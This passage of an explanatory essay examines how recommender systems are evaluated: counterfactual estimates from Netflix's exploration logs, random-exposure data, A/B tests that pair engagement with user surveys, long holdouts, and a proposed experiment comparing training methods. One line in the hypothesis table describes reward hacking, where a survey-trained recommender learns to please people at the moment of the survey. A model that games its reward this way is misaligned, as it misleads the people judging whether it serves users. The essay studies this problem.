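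This method has an advantage over hidden-item tests because it scores a recommendation by how it turned out. The steering model would get credit for recommending a drama to Ana if the service had sometimes shown dramas to people like her and recorded their ratings. But the service must know how likely it was to make each logged recommendation, and it must sometimes have recommended whatever the new model would recommend. If it picked at random from 1,000 titles, its choice would match the new model's on about one visit in a thousand. Chidambaram and colleagues reject inverse propensity weighting because a large service's logging policy is often too complex to estimate and may be nearly deterministic.

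### Netflix's counterfactual measurements

Netflix can partly avoid this problem because some of its recommenders include an exploration module, which varies what members see and records the probability of each selection. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a framework that uses these records to estimate what members would have done without a particular item or model decision.

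The number of plays overstates an item's contribution, because if the item were removed, the recommender would show something else and members might play that instead. For a single-stage recommender, the framework simulates a "leave-one-out" policy, which recommends the model's top choice, or its second choice if the top choice is the removed item. The item's value is the difference in estimated reward between the normal policy and this one, calculated separately for each position on the page and then combined.

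Simulating this through several stages is expensive, so for those systems the framework multiplies two quantities:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the gain from showing an item when it is eligible, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is eligible. In an invented example, a homepage row of crime series is eligible in 1,000 sessions, half of them by crime fans.

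| Members | Chance of showing the row | Sessions with it | Of these, with a play | Sessions without it | Of these, with a play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fans | 0.8 | 400 | 280 | 100 | 66 |
| Others | 0.2 | 100 | 42 | 400 | 160 |

Members played something in 64.4% of the sessions with the row and 45.2% of those without it, but most of that 19-percentage-point gap exists because the service showed the row mainly to fans, who play more anyway. Weighting each session by the recorded probabilities gives 56% with the row and 53% without it, a gain of three points. If the row is eligible in a fifth of all sessions, its incrementality is 0.6 points.

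Netflix uses the framework across several recommenders. To check it, the team removed homepage rows in 11 live tests and compared the loss of engagement with the framework's estimates. The R², which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow each other, was 0.82. That is a good result, though with 11 tests the plausible range is roughly 0.45 to 0.95. The people who create rows can now judge an idea without waiting for a live test. In another case, a sudden drop in one title's score led engineers to discover that they had misattributed some of its positive labels, which a model would otherwise have kept learning from.

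The team could make these estimates only where there was exploration. It also required at least 100 observations per row and limited extreme probabilities. These steps make the results more stable, but they add bias and leave out rows that members rarely see.

The choice of reward matters more for user benefit than any of this. The framework can use clicks or retention, and the 11 tests measured engagement. With engagement as the reward, removing a series that keeps members from sleeping would count as a loss. But the same method could use survey answers as the reward, to estimate how satisfied members would have been under a different recommender.

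### Data from randomly shown items

If a service shows items at random, every item has the same known chance of appearing, so people's responses no longer reflect an earlier recommender's choices. But Kang and colleagues found that a correction for exposure can do better on such data and worse on the items people choose in the usual way.

A recommender mostly shows people items they are likely to choose, so better average accuracy on random items doesn't guarantee better recommendations. A model could correctly predict that someone would dislike 990 titles out of 1,000 and still put the other ten in the wrong order.

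Random data are also inefficient for finding excellent recommendations. If a user would love one title in a hundred, ten random titles have only about a 10% chance of including one. Making a small share of recommendations random is probably still worthwhile, even though the people who receive them get worse suggestions, because no amount of ordinary logging provides the same information. But the resulting data are more useful for finding model errors that ordinary logs don't reveal than for measuring the service people actually get.

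### Live tests of engagement

An online experiment, or A/B test, assigns users at random to different recommenders and compares how the groups behave. It needs no propensities and no assumptions about missing ratings, because users respond to the real recommendations. Netflix measured the small engagement gains of GenRec and GenPage this way.

A test can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) recounts a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug made the search results much worse. Queries per user rose sharply because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own randomised experiments, its engagement ranking increased time spent compared with a chronological feed. Yet the participants in their study didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking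 selected. A test that measured only engagement would have favoured the ranking without revealing this problem.

A short test can be misleading even about retention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains how this happens when a change helps one group and harms another. Suppose 100 devoted and 100 casual users join a service each month. With the old recommender, 2% of devoted and 20% of casual users leave each month, so their numbers settle at 5,000 and 500. A new recommender changes these rates to 2.5% and 14%. In the first month of a test with that mix of users, 195 people leave instead of 200, which looks like an improvement. But in the long run, the service would have 4,000 devoted and about 714 casual users, 14% fewer in total.

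### When engagement and satisfaction are both measured

Adding a survey to an A/B test can show whether engagement and users' own reports move together. They did in the tests of survey-trained systems by Meta and by Li and colleagues at Kuaishou. Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure also rose, by about 0.04%.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X that ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, using a browser extension to change what people saw. Most of the alternatives were meant to reduce political hostility. For example, one moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a range of credible sources.

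| Test | Length | Engagement | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Not stated | Total engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the app | 7 days | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankers pooled | 6 months | X +0.32 minutes a day, Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 | Experience index −0.038 standard deviations |

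The index combined four questions about people's experiences on social media over the previous two weeks. It fell, while time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook and Reddit. The single pooled figure can't show whether the people who spent longer on X were the ones who had worse experiences. But the two rankers with the largest drops in the index, the one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes, both appeared to increase time on X.

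The effects were small, and the experiment covered only desktop use. The rankers slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, as intended, but had no detectable effect on well-being. Even so, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that people spend more time on a service only when they like it better.

*Retentive Relevance*, a study from Meta, suggests why a company might not notice such a gap. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries about individual videos, including ones they had skipped. They asked users whether the video was worth their time and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. A model using only behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answers about returning raised accuracy to 83%, but adding the answers about whether the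 video was worth their time made no difference.

One video among dozens can't do much to bring someone back, so this doesn't prove that worthwhile content is irrelevant to retention. But a company that chose survey questions by how well they predict return would keep the question about returning and drop the one closer to user benefit. In a 14-day test, ranking with the question about returning raised sessions per user by 0.03%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Fewer complaints are a good sign, but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish longer-term value to users.

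Published company tests probably overrepresent changes that raise both engagement and satisfaction, because companies launch and write up these changes but may never publish ones that raise satisfaction and lower engagement. The Meta and Kuaishou results therefore show that the two can improve together, but not how often they do. Both companies had also trained their models on the survey question they used to judge success.

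### Keeping a comparison group for a year

A long holdout can reveal effects that take time to appear. Either a random group of users stays on the old version for months after everyone else has changed, or the test itself runs for that long. *Notifications* (2023) quotes Meta's analytics team on a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, but the team suspected that the apparent trade-off between satisfaction and usage was temporary, and kept the test going for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended higher than with the normal number of notifications, and satisfaction rose too. If the team had stopped early, it would have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces usage.

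Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old system and some users to put up with it. Participants also drop out over time. Of the 16,823 people who completed Stray and colleagues' first survey, 3,739 completed the last. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankers, but every long test needs that check, because the users a recommender has driven away are the least likely to answer. A holdout that records only usage, like a short engagement test, can't show whether the recommender serves its users better.

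### A test that could tell the explanations apart

No published experiment has compared the main training methods for generative recommenders by asking users about their recommendations later. Such a test could start with one imitating model and make three versions:

- **Imitation:** further training on logged choices, all with equal weight
- **Reward weighting:** the same choices, weighted by behaviour such as finishing a series or returning to the service
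- **Survey reward:** training towards answers people give just after watching

The service would assign users to the versions at random for at least six months. Everything else, including the catalogue, model size and amount of exploration, should be identical. Each version should retrain only on its own users' data. Otherwise the imitating model would learn from choices that the other two had influenced, and the differences between the versions would shrink.

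The researchers would then ask a random sample of users about randomly chosen recommendations, one day later and again after a month. They might ask "Looking back, are you glad you watched this?" and "Would you rather have spent the time on something else?" They should also ask about whole evenings, because someone can enjoy every episode and still regret spending the evening that way. They should not use any of these answers for training.

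Both the share and the number of regretted plays matter. If one group watches ten titles a week and regrets two, and another watches six and regrets one, the second group regrets fewer titles and a smaller share of them. But it is also glad to have watched only five titles, compared with eight for the first group. To learn which group would prefer the other's recommendations, researchers have to ask users about the week as a whole.

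| Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Logged choices already reflect what is good for users | Another version reduces regret, and users are at least as satisfied |
| Weighting by behaviour serves users better than imitation | Engagement rises, but regret doesn't fall |
| Survey rewards serve users better than imitation | Answers to the training question improve, but later answers to other questions don't |
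| Engagement is a good enough measure of benefit | The version with the most engagement gets worse later answers than another |

The third result would be reward hacking, since the model would have learned to please people at the moment of the survey. Finding no difference would support the first hypothesis only if the test was large enough to detect one. Suppose users regret 10% of plays under imitation, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 9%. They need about 14,400 answers per group, by the rule of thumb used earlier for retention. At Kuaishou's response rate of under 2%, they would have to send more than 720,000 surveys per group.

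Smaller services would struggle to get enough answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, an academic news recommender with regular readers. Its short weekly surveys drew very few responses, and its team is considering incentives. Paying a random sample to answer would probably be better than surveying everyone and hearing from 2%, because a high response rate limits how much differences between people who reply and people who don't can skew the results.

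### Why companies seldom publish such results

A large platform could run this test, and some may already have run parts of it privately. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* suggests that one reason platforms don't disclose such tests is that openness about an earlier experiment caused Facebook more trouble than secrecy would have. In 2014, Facebook employees and academic collaborators published an experiment that removed emotional posts from people's feeds and found that their own language changed. Critics objected strongly that users hadn't known or consented. According to *PME*, no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since.

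Figures on regret would be especially awkward. If a company found that its users regretted a fifth of their viewing, competitors could use the figure in advertisements and plaintiffs could use it as evidence, at a time when states are suing Meta over the design of its apps. The company would also have to explain why it hadn't changed the recommender. These are guesses about motives, but the incentives are easy to see.

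*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, based on a workshop with people from seven platforms, argues, however, that companies face many of the same technical obstacles and would benefit from sharing what they learn. Companies could also avoid publishing full figures. Netflix already reports some results only as relative changes, and companies could answer the scientific question by reporting the difference in regret between two training methods, without revealing how much regret there is.

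Outside researchers can do some of this testing without a company's permission, as Stray and colleagues did with a browser extension. But an extension can only rearrange, remove or add posts on a desktop screen. It can't retrain a company's generative recommender, so comparing the three versions directly requires either a company's cooperation or an independent service with far more users than POPROX.
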